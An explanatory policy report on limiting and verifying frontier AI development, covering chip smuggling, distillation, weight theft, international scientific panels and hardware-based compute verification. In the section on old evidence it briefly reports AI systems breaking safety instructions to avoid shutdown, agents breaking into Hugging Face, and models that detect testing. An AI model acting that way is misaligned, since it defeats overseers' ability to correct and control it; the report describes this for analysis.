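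The choice also depends on which years matter most. Selling chips gives Chinese developers more compute immediately, while denying them chips would strengthen Huawei gradually. Someone who expects the most dangerous AI systems within a few years therefore has good reason to prefer denial, even if it speeds up Chinese chipmaking later. A second complete supply chain is a greater concern if the contest is expected to last decades. *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, in The Business Times, points out that Huang's argument about Huawei's protected market still holds despite the scandal around him. If Huawei could one day supply other countries with competitive chips in large numbers, the United States could no longer use export licences to decide who can train a frontier model.

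## What erodes a small field of developers

Counts of frontier developers range from five to about a dozen, depending on the definition. The simplest definition uses training compute. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 such models from 12 developers in four countries.

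The largest training runs had grown in the meantime. The largest on the list, for xAI's Grok-3, took about 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations, and only five developers had come within a factor of ten of it.

| Definition | Developers | Where they are |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ operations, March 2023 | 1 | United States |
| Above 10²⁵ operations, mid-2025 | 12 | United States 7, China 3, France 1, Saudi Arabia 1 |
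| Within a factor of ten of the largest known run, mid-2025 | 5 | United States 5 |

These counts are rough. Epoch AI inferred many of the figures from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and it could not rule out that another 22 models had passed 10²⁵. Compute is also an imperfect guide to ability. The 12 include the Saudi oil company Aramco but not DeepSeek, whose V3 model came close to the best American ones.

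Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) defines frontier developers more broadly, including both the companies with the most compute and those with less compute but competitive models, such as the leading Chinese laboratories. The five leading American companies had the most compute in 2025 and 2026. Adding the Chinese companies with competitive models brings the total to perhaps ten companies in two countries.

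The number of models above any fixed threshold will grow quickly. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. They expect only 14 to 16 models a year to exceed a threshold that moves with the largest training run and is set at a tenth of its size. So the leading group may stay small while the group a few years behind it becomes large.

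### Smuggled chips

Nobody knows how many AI chips smugglers have taken into China. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, although customs records can also differ for reasons unrelated to smuggling. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, $3.2 billion would buy 80,000 chips. That is more than twice the 32,000 H100s needed for a 90-day run of 10²⁶ operations, but smuggled chips probably go to many buyers.

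In November 2026 the US Commerce and Justice departments said that prosecutors had charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. In one case, three men linked to the server maker Super Micro Computer face charges over $2.5 billion in sales, according to TechRadar's *The biggest heist of the US-China Chip War*. Prosecutors allege that more than $510 million of servers went to China. The company says the alleged conduct broke its rules.

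An Nvidia spokesman said in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* (Maruccia, 2025) that data centres are too complex to build easily from smuggled parts and that Nvidia does not repair restricted products. This argument is more persuasive for the case he was discussing, which involved hundreds of chips, than for a case involving complete servers worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

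The investigation of Megaspeed, the Singapore data-centre company, shows how slowly enforcement can move. The Commerce Department opened it in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In June 2025 American agents and Singapore police inspected the company, and Nvidia stopped selling to it. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. In November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*, in The Free Press Journal, reports that the department cited a significant risk of diversion. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and neither department has announced charges against it.

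The blacklisting came about two years after the first suspicions, roughly the time Nvidia takes to bring out a new generation of chips. Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls at the National Security Council, says in HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026) that Megaspeed might still be able to buy chips made abroad because the department did not apply the foreign direct product rule to it. According to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, the Senate passed a bill that would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines their information leads to, but the House had not yet voted on it.

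Renting chips may matter more than smuggling them. According to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026. A former OpenAI researcher claims that DeepSeek, Moonshot and others developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which American companies may not export to China. Even if he is right, the developers could have rented the chips abroad, which was largely legal until November.

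### Chips made in China

Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, cannot make enough of them to meet demand even in China, its rotating chairman Eric Xu said in September 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). Its chips are also several years behind Nvidia's.

| Chip | Release | 8-bit operations per second (thousand trillion) |
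|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 2023 | 2 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 1 |
| Nvidia R200 | Late 2026 | 17.5 |
| Huawei Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 | 2 |
| Huawei Ascend 980 | 2029 | 7.2 |

Tom's Hardware lists the H200 at 4, but that figure assumes a shortcut, skipping zeros, that developers seldom use in training. Measured the same way, Huawei should catch up with the H200 in early 2027, more than three years late. Huawei's planned 2029 chip would still be less than half as fast as Nvidia's 2026 chip.

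Huawei makes up for slower chips by connecting more of them, which uses much more electricity. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. On paper they would match about 80,000 H200s. CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (2026) puts the price at roughly $37,000 per chip, so the 160,000 Ascends would cost about $6 billion.

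DeepSeek intends these chips for running models, and Chinese laboratories still train mostly on Nvidia hardware. A better test will come in 2027, when DeepSeek plans to train its V5 model mainly on Huawei chips. Memory is another bottleneck. No Chinese manufacturer can yet produce high-bandwidth memory in volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026), and Huawei does not disclose who makes its own. CNews reports that Chinese AI chip prices rose by 20% to 50% in two months as memory ran short.

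### Learning from a rival's model

A developer with too few chips can avoid some of the work by training its model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. Companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude model. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* named six Chinese firms and called distillation the "critical core" of their development. China rejects the accusations.

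The agencies' evidence for that last claim is weak. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train V3 and R1, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after both came out. They may mean later versions of V3 and R1. The amount of text is also small compared with what a developer needs to train a model from scratch. If an average exchange had 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), 16 million exchanges would come to 32 billion tokens, or about 0.2% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3. Good examples matter far more in the last stages of training than their volume suggests, so distillation may still have saved these companies months of work, but it can't replace the chips needed for the rest of training.

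American developers may also use distillation. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a report that Thinking Machines, an American laboratory, used a Moonshot model to generate early training data. Developers can block suspicious accounts, but rivals also buy records of other customers' conversations, which are much harder to control. A company that relies on distillation needs someone else to build the stronger model first, so distillation does more to help followers catch up sooner than to create new leaders.

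### Published and stolen weights

Open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber capabilities by six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. In October 2026, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was that far behind the best closed models on Epoch's index of cyber tests.

That lag is a useful estimate of how long defenders have after a hacking ability first appears in a closed model before anyone can download a model with that ability. The estimate covers only hacking, and the lag may differ in biology or in long, unsupervised projects. The real lag may be longer, because developers sometimes tune their models to do well on tests and closed developers have models they have not released.

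The lag is even weaker evidence of how many organisations can train such a model. Of the thousands that can run GLM-5.3, only a few could have built it. Downloading it still gives a weaker developer a good starting point, because adapting a finished model costs far less than training a new one.

A thief who takes a closed developer's weights gets a frontier model with no lag. Few thefts are on the public record, but others may have gone unnoticed. In 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week they were circulating online. A 2024 RAND report on securing model weights described 38 kinds of attack and five levels of protection, and concluded that no developer could yet reach the highest level, which is meant to withstand the most capable states. A thief would still need chips to run the model and researchers to improve it.

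### What keeps the field small anyway

Even without policy, the cost of staying at the frontier keeps most organisations out. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of that spending goes to serving customers, but revenue from customers also funds the next training run. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

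The newest models also keep getting more expensive to train, so even companies that have trained a large model may be unable to afford the next one. Inflection, an American start-up, trained two of the 33 models on Epoch's list before most of its staff left for Microsoft in 2024.

The leaders don't have all the chips, though. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the share of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI at 20% to 30% of the world total at the end of 2025, and the share of Google's and Meta's laboratories at roughly 15%. Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of what they use, and a newcomer with enough money could in principle do the same. Some of the current leaders would probably drop out if investors lost interest, and other developers could join if chips became plentiful.

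### Security rules, open release and licences

Governments can influence the number of developers through more than export controls. Security standards for model weights are the easiest option to justify, because preventing theft is worthwhile whatever one thinks about competition, and a government can impose them on its own companies without foreign consent. However, these standards don't limit the spread of weights that a company chooses to publish.

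Limits on open release would be much harder to make effective, because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Singh reports that American policymakers have discussed restricting the Chinese models since Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026. A law against downloading them would deter American businesses, many of which use them because they are cheap, but would not stop people in other countries.

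A government could also require a licence to train above a certain amount of compute, and refuse some applicants or make security a condition. The European Union's AI Act does not require a licence. It imposes duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but does not limit how many there can be. If Kumar and Manning's forecast is right, an agency that licensed models at that fixed level would soon have to handle hundreds of them. A threshold that rises with the frontier would suit a small agency better, but it would also let older dangerous abilities spread without a licence.

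### The danger of too few developers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) against trying to limit AI to a few developers. The knowledge is already widespread, they say, so enforcement would have to become ever more intrusive as the cost of building models fell. They also think success would be dangerous, because a few companies would gain great economic and political power and a flaw in one of their models would affect everyone who depended on it. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society resilient, for example by helping defenders use AI to find and fix weaknesses in software, which works better when many people can study and adapt the models.

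They also think that training costs are insignificant for states and rich companies. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's current spending rate of almost $40 billion a year, which is more than most countries spend on their armed forces. The claim is much more plausible for abilities a year or two behind the frontier, and a policy of permanently denying access to those abilities would probably fail in the way they describe.

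Supporters of limits can reply that delay gives defenders time to build resilience. If a closed model can find flaws in widely used software, its developer can give defenders access first, leaving them several months to make repairs before an open model can find the same flaws. The same delay helps less against a new pathogen, because developing and distributing a vaccine may take longer. The two sides differ mainly over whether wide access would help defenders more than attackers, and the answer probably varies by threat.

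Delay does not address the worry about power. Regulators can supervise a few companies more closely than many, but a few very rich companies can also put more pressure on regulators. Since high costs already limit the field to a few companies, banning open weights would remove one of the few checks on the leaders' prices and influence. Governments that want few developers therefore also need strong rules on competition and disclosure, which are easier to pass before the companies become indispensable.

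### Few developers or few countries

Domestic regulation requires a small number of companies, but a treaty requires only a small number of countries. If a sixth American company reached the frontier, a treaty between the United States and China would be no harder to negotiate, because American law could bind all six. But the American regulator would have another company to inspect, and the other five would face more competitive pressure to cut corners.

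Smuggling, distillation and Huawei's chips mostly strengthen developers in China, which any serious treaty would have to include anyway. Blocking these routes may slow China down, but it will not reduce the number of governments that must agree. It could even make agreement harder if a growing American lead convinces Washington that it doesn't need limits. Publishing model weights doesn't add parties to a treaty on training frontier models, but it greatly increases the number of people a treaty on misuse would have to cover.

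A third country entering the field would change the negotiations more. Huawei has explored sales in Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times, and one of its chairmen has talked about offering the world an alternative to American chips. But as long as Huawei can't meet demand in China, any other government that wants to train a frontier model will still depend largely on American-designed chips.

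## International scientific assessment: how expert agreement is produced

Governments rarely accept limits on a technology unless they think it is dangerous, so even a treaty between two countries needs some shared view of the danger. A scientific assessment is the usual way to create that shared view. The experts who write it mainly judge which of thousands of existing studies deserve trust, and present the result in a form that officials can use. They seldom do new experiments.

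### How experts gain influence

The political scientist Peter Haas gave the best-known account of how experts change what governments want. In a 1992 article, he defined an "epistemic community" as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a subject and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share values, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a commitment to some kind of policy. Politicians facing an unfamiliar problem turn to these experts for advice, and some of the experts take government jobs where they can act on their own advice.

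Haas studied this process around the Mediterranean, where governments agreed in the 1970s on a plan to reduce marine pollution. Algeria was hostile at first, fearing that environmental rules would hold back its industry. Ecologists and marine scientists later gained influence in several governments, and Haas found that those countries became the plan's strongest supporters. It is hard to establish whether the scientists caused this support, though, because a government that already wants cleaner water is more likely to hire ecologists.

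Many assessments have had little effect. Ronald Mitchell and three colleagues examined why in *Global Environmental Assessments* (2006) and concluded that an assessment influences people who see it as credible, relevant to a decision they face, and fair to their interests and knowledge. Improving one of these qualities can damage another. For example, if governments choose more of an assessment's authors, they may consider the process fairer, but scientists may trust the result less.

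### The climate panel

Two United Nations agencies founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988. A small group of independent scientists was already advising on greenhouse gases, but according to Shardul Agrawala's 1998 history of the panel's origins, the United States wanted a body in which governments took part. American agencies disagreed about how serious the problem was, but they could all accept a slow official review.

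The climate panel's procedure gives governments a role at almost every stage. They nominate authors and elect the bureau of scientists that makes the selection. Other experts review the first draft, and experts and governments review the second. For the 2021 volume on physical science, 234 authors dealt with 78,007 comments. Government delegates must then approve the summary for policymakers line by line and by consensus, but the authors can refuse wording that contradicts the underlying chapters.

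The panel also uses fixed terms for probability. "Likely" means a chance of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "extremely likely" at least 95%. Readers can therefore follow how its judgement changed.

| Year | Judgement about human influence on recent warming |
|---|---|
| 1990 | Warming might still be natural; clear detection unlikely for a decade or more |
| 1995 | The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence |
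| 2001 | Likely to have caused most of it |
| 2007 | Very likely |
| 2013 | Extremely likely |
| 2021 | Unequivocal that human influence has warmed the planet |

A government that approved a summary line by line can't easily dismiss it later. But delegates can also remove what they dislike. In 2014 they cut figures grouping countries' emissions by income from one summary, although the figures stayed in the full report. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) notes that approval has become harder as climate change has grown more politicised, and that a full cycle of reports takes six to seven years.

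The panel's first climate report came out in 1990. That December, the UN General Assembly opened negotiations on a treaty, and governments signed the climate convention in June 1992, three years before the panel found a discernible human influence on the climate. Governments had similarly limited CFCs before anyone proved what caused the ozone hole. Scientists agreed that emissions were building up and would warm the planet, which was enough for governments to start acting.

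The convention required countries to report their emissions and created regular meetings, but it set no binding limits. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits for rich countries. A few months before its adoption, the US Senate voted 95–0 against any agreement that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy, and the United States never ratified the protocol. Annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than 60% since 1990, while scientific agreement has become stronger.

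Emissions might have risen further without the panel. Many countries set net-zero targets after its 2018 report on 1.5 °C of warming, though cheaper solar power and public protests also made those targets easier to adopt. The panel could not make cutting emissions cheap or persuade each country that its own sacrifice was worthwhile. In January 2026 the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave both the convention and the panel it had helped to found.

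### Agreement about what, exactly

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, a 2012 paper by the economists Barrett and Dannenberg, suggests that some kinds of scientific agreement help cooperation much more than others. In its experiment, players contributed money to avert a shared disaster. Groups usually succeeded when they knew how much they had to raise, even if they were unsure how bad the disaster would be, but cooperation collapsed when they were unsure of the amount needed.

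For example, suppose each of ten countries would lose 4 units by showing restraint and 10 units in a disaster. If experts establish that all ten must show restraint to prevent the disaster, a country that doesn't would avoid losing 4 units but lose 10. Each country therefore has good reason to show restraint as long as it expects the others to.

If the number of countries needed is instead equally likely to be any number from one to ten, one country dropping out raises the chance of disaster by only 0.1. That country's expected loss is 10 × 0.1 = 1, but it saves 4, so it is better off by 3 whatever the others do. All ten countries therefore drop out, and disaster is certain. These are the same incentives as in the CFC example without a trade ban.

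Uncertainty about the size of the disaster does less to undermine cooperation. If the loss is equally likely to be 5 or 15, the average is still 10, and countries that weigh only the average will still comply when they know that they all have to.

Applied to AI, the model suggests that governments might not change their behaviour much in response to general agreement that humans could lose control of advanced systems. Knowing which abilities or training methods make loss of control likely would help more, but scientists can't yet say. However, the model leaves out domestic politics. An alarming report may also move voters, who can push a government further than its own calculation of costs would.

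### Two assessments of AI

The British government commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report at a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped develop modern machine learning. Britain's technology department, DSIT (2024), published an interim version on 17 May 2024, aiming to create a "shared, science-based, up-to-date understanding" of the safety of advanced AI. The first full edition followed in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers who commented on drafts, but the writers decide the final text.

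The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, as governments had agreed to do at a UN summit the year before. Minkara (2026), writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, traces the idea to an advisory body that spent nearly a year looking for gaps in international discussions of AI. The Secretary-General proposed 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* (2026). The members serve until February 2029.

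Governments normally approve such appointments without a vote, but the United States asked for one. The Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that America's allies voted in favour, as did Russia and China. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). Ukraine abstained because of the Russian nominee's ties to state institutions, including a bank.

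| | Climate panel | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the authors | Scientists whom governments have elected | The chair and secretariat | Secretary-General proposes, General Assembly appoints |
| Governments' role in the text | Review drafts and approve the summary | Nominate advisers, who comment on drafts | None |
| From creation to first report | About two years | Six months | Ten months |
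| Usual interval | Six to seven years | About a year | One year |

According to the Council on Foreign Relations, developing countries wanted governments to have a modest channel for guiding the UN panel, while richer countries opposed any such influence. Both sides wanted to keep technology companies at a distance, yet four of the 40 members work mainly for large American ones. The founding resolution did not settle how the panel should make its own rules, so Britain urged the members to agree on how they would handle evidence and differences of opinion, and to publish the result.

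Because the UN panel does not need government approval for its reports, it can publish much faster than the climate panel, and no delegation can delete a finding. But governments have also not committed themselves to the findings, so a minister who dislikes one can say that the government never agreed to it.

### What the experts agree on

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five days before governments met in Geneva for a new Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel (2026) found that AI's abilities are advancing faster than anyone's capacity to measure or govern them, and that a few companies in a few countries control frontier development. It also found that nobody can guarantee that AI agents, which plan and act with little supervision, will obey their instructions.

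The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report covers similar ground but concentrates on risks from general-purpose AI. It sorts them into misuse, malfunctions and the wider effects of mass adoption, according to The Standard's *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns*. Its experts agree that attackers already use AI to find software flaws and write malicious code, but they don't have enough data to say whether attackers or defenders have gained more. The 2025 edition described deep disagreement about losing control of AI, which some experts considered implausible and others likely.

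The UN panel's list of unresolved questions includes how far AI raises the risk of a deliberately caused pandemic and whether existing AI rules are effective. The panel also cites one study in which employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% in relative terms, and Danish data that show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages.

Readers cannot easily tell how confident the UN panel is in each finding. Its members declare a "broad consensus" and none has to endorse every point, but they do not grade individual findings on a scale like the climate panel's. Their mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it, and they did not always keep to that. In one passage they describe moving from moderating content to regulating the design of AI systems as the "most urgent governance shift required". Some governments will agree, but others may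 take such statements as proof that the panel has an agenda.

### How far experts disagree

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, is the largest survey of AI researchers' views on these risks. It had 2,778 respondents in late 2023, all of whom had published at leading conferences or in leading journals. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome that bad.

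The wording affected forecasts of progress much more. In aggregate, respondents gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked about fully automating every occupation, they gave the same chance by 2116. The two questions differ too slightly in meaning to explain a 69-year gap.

Discussion doesn't necessarily lead experts to agree. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI specialists put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38%. Participants could earn money by persuading one another, but the gap remained. The institute later brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for weeks of reading and argument. At the end, the median estimate was still 20% in the worried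 group and 0.12% among the sceptics.

The two groups disagreed less about the distant future. Over the next thousand years, the worried group put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI at about 40% and the sceptics at about 30%. Much of their dispute was therefore about speed, which matters a great deal to a government deciding whether to act this decade.

Events have settled some narrower disputes. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6%. Several AI systems reached that standard in 2025. Both groups underestimated progress on this question, which is a reason to doubt precise figures from either, though it does not show who is right about extinction. All of these surveys predate the AI agents of 2026.

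Economists disagree even when they make the same assumptions about technology. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites forecasts ranging from an effect on productivity of less than 1% over ten years to a tenfold rise in output if machines take over nearly all work. In a recent survey, the median economist expected productivity to grow by about 1.2% a year up to 2030, or 1.9–2.0% if AI advances rapidly. Most of the disagreement was between economists considering the same scenario for AI progress, so better evidence about AI's abilities would settle only a small part of the economic debate.

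### Old evidence and future systems

AI changes so quickly that even an annual report can become outdated while governments are still using it. The UN panel cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks AI agents can complete has doubled every four to seven months. If authors stop adding evidence six months before publication and governments use the report for a year, the evidence will be 18 months old by the end of that year. Over those 18 months, the tasks would become about 6 times longer at the slower rate (2^(18/7)) and about 23 times longer at the faster rate (2^(18/4)). Over the climate panel's seven-year cycle, even the slower rate would make them about 4,000 times longer.

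Bengio's group had this problem with its first full edition. The group finished writing in early December 2024. Before publication in late January, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored far higher than earlier models on several difficult tests, and Bengio had to add a note about the results. The group has since published shorter updates between editions.

The UN panel can also issue thematic briefs between its annual reports. The main examples in its July report of AI systems breaking safety instructions to avoid shutdown came from laboratories. On 21 September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the panel released its first brief. Bengio, who also co-chairs this panel, said the conditions for losing control had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory" (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Key Risk Factors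 for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026).

The panel therefore updated its account in less than twelve weeks. This speed meant less checking, since thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports and the panel released this one as an unedited advance version. The same day, 22 countries declared that AI must remain under human control, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. The brief probably did not cause the declaration, because diplomats usually negotiate such texts in advance. The incident itself may have influenced the countries more than any assessment of it.

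The most dangerous AI systems do not exist yet, and publishing faster does not solve that problem. Climate scientists could check their models against past temperatures, and they had understood the basic physics for more than a century. AI researchers have no comparable theory of how a much more capable model will behave. They extrapolate from current models, some of which can detect when someone is testing them. At a press event in September, Bengio distinguished what scientists know from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate" and still disagree about (The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*). Another panel member, Joelle Barral of Google DeepMind, said at the same event that "investing in fear is not that helpful".

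Assessors can make more progress by asking narrower questions, and governments can act on the answers without taking a view on human extinction. For example, assessors can find out whether a current model finds serious flaws in widely used software, even though they cannot establish whether AI will escape human control within ten years. The UN panel reports that developers of the Firefox browser fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026, after they began using advanced models. One model also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

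### Working around American opposition

The American objection to the UN panel matters more than most countries' would, because most frontier developers are American. These companies know more about their models than outsiders do, and government experts mainly see the test results that companies choose to share. The panel cannot demand access, but the United States can, at least from its own companies. American support would also make the panel's conclusions harder to dismiss in Washington.

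Despite the objection, the panel includes two members from the United States and two from China, all serving in a personal capacity. The American delegate attacked the UN's role rather than any scientific finding, so the administration might accept the same evidence more readily from another body. But its broader hostility to international rules on AI suggests that a different forum would not remove all of its doubts.

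Joint testing is another way to produce expert agreement, because governments may trust a measurement more if their own specialists helped to make it. In November 2024 the United States, Britain and Singapore led a trial in which government institutes tested the same open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1. Small differences in how testers set up a test can change the score, so the institutes were learning to agree on methods before they had to agree on conclusions. Seismologists preparing for a nuclear test ban similarly ran trial exchanges of data years before a treaty existed.

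China does not belong to the network of institutes that organised the trial. A joint exercise with China would raise security concerns if it involved a secret model or sensitive tests, such as tests of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon. American and Chinese scientists could start by testing open-weight models for less sensitive abilities, since each side can already download and examine the other's weights.

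## Verification through hardware: how it would work and how long it would take

Joint tests of published models may help American and Chinese scientists agree about a danger, but they don't show what either country is training in private. To learn that, each government would need some way to observe the other's computers. Most proposals for verifying AI agreements start with hardware because it is much easier to observe than software.

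Suppose two countries agree to declare every training run above 10²⁶ operations and to test the resulting model before anyone uses it. Each would want to know where the other's AI chips are, how much computation went into each model, and what the computation was for. A complete map of a country's chips wouldn't show whether their owners were training models or serving customers, and perfect records from one data centre wouldn't reveal an undeclared run in another.

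Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, start from possible agreements and judge which ones states could verify today and which they could verify after five years of serious effort. They think states can't yet verify rules about the calculations in data centres, but could after those five years. The main candidates follow, roughly in order of readiness.

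| Mechanism | Input | Output | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection and inventories | Lists of chips and access to buildings | Evidence that the listed chips are there | Usable now |
| Location by signal delay | Timed replies from a chip to servers in known places | A maximum distance from each server | Needs engineering but no new research |
| Signed reports from the chip | A secret key in the chip and a record of its software | A report that outsiders can authenticate | On sale, but not secure enough for a treaty |
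| Expiring licences | A signed permission and a counter or clock | A chip that runs, slows down or stops | Needs research and development |
| Network monitoring | Traffic between groups of chips | Signs of which chips are working together | Limits on cluster size soon; limits built into chips speculative |
| Jointly trusted data centre | Encrypted records of a training run | Agreed findings, such as "match" or "no match" | A few years of serious effort |
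| Flexible on-chip guarantees | The chip's instructions and data, plus agreed rules | Proof of compliance, or a refusal to run | Needs research; strong versions could take several years |

### Counting and locating chips

Inspectors could begin with a list of serial numbers as soon as a host let them in. They don't have to find every chip. If a fraction *f* of the listed chips is missing and inspectors look for *n* of them at random, the chance that they discover a gap is about

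1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If a data centre declared 100,000 chips but had secretly sent 1,000 of them elsewhere, checking 300 serial numbers would expose the gap with a probability of 95%. If only 100 chips were missing, inspectors would have to check about 3,000 for the same probability. The visit must also be unannounced, because an owner with enough notice could borrow chips to fill the racks. Inspections take a lot of labour and show only what was in the building that day.

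A list of chips is only useful if it is complete. Fewer than two dozen plants made advanced chips in 2023, so inspectors could register each new chip at the factory and compare the number made with the number declared, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. Heat and electricity use may also reveal undeclared data centres. With servers and cooling, 32,000 H100s would draw roughly 45 megawatts. But climate simulations use a lot of power too, and Ansari found no published estimate of how often power readings would raise a false alarm.

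Signal delay can check a chip's location between visits. A server at a known place sends the chip an unpredictable number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 5 milliseconds, the signals have travelled at most 1,000 km there and back, so the chip is no more than 500 km away:

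200 km per ms × 5 ms ÷ 2 = 500 km

Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from there by fibre would take at least 26 milliseconds. If a chip replied to a server in Singapore in 5 milliseconds, that would be good evidence that it was not in Shenzhen. Radio signals travel faster than signals in fibre, at about 300 km per millisecond, so a very cautious verifier would assume the chip could be up to 750 km from the server, instead of 500 km.

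A slow reply is much weaker evidence, because cables take detours, networks get congested, and each millisecond the chip spends on its signature adds 100 km to the calculated limit. The test can therefore clear a chip of suspicion but can't show that someone has smuggled it. It is also less useful near a border. A data centre in Hanoi, about 150 km from China, would need a nearby server and a reply within about 1.5 milliseconds.

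The researchers Asher Brass and Onni Aarne, whose work Ansari summarises, estimated that several dozen servers could check chips' locations worldwide for less than $1 million over several years. They also thought that H100s already had the security functions needed to sign their replies to the servers, so companies could add the check to many existing chips through software. But a chip's location does not show who is using it, so a Chinese company that rents computing in Malaysia would pass the test.

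### Signed reports and expiring licences

Nvidia already sells chips that let others verify some facts about them. It gives each H100 a secret key at the factory. When the chip starts up, it checks that its basic software is genuine. It can then sign a report of its configuration that outsiders can authenticate. Nvidia developed this feature for cloud customers who don't want to have to trust the company that runs the servers.

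A treaty would need reports on how much computation the chips had done. H100s already count their operations, memory use and data traffic, but engineers designed these counters for finding faults, and software can access them too easily for a verifier to rely on them. Even with accurate counts, someone would have to add up the reports from every chip used in a run without missing any or counting the same work twice. Ansari notes that the protected mode on current chips did not yet work for jobs spread over several of them. Nvidia says its newest system, Vera Rubin, extends the protection to a rack of 72 chips, which is a major advance, but a frontier cluster has far more chips than that.

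A licence that expires goes further, because the chip stops working properly unless someone renews the licence. In one RAND proposal, the chip's performance would fall to 1% when the licence ran out. Intel has sold processors with features that customers pay to unlock, so the basic idea has a commercial precedent. A licence could also expire after a set number of operations. For example, 3.1 × 10²¹ operations would keep an H100 busy for about 90 days.

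The engineer James Petrie has designed small security blocks, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, that would control essential parts of a chip. Ten thousand blocks would use fewer than 400 million transistors, less than 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. They would therefore take up little space on the chip, but nobody has publicly shown a working version.

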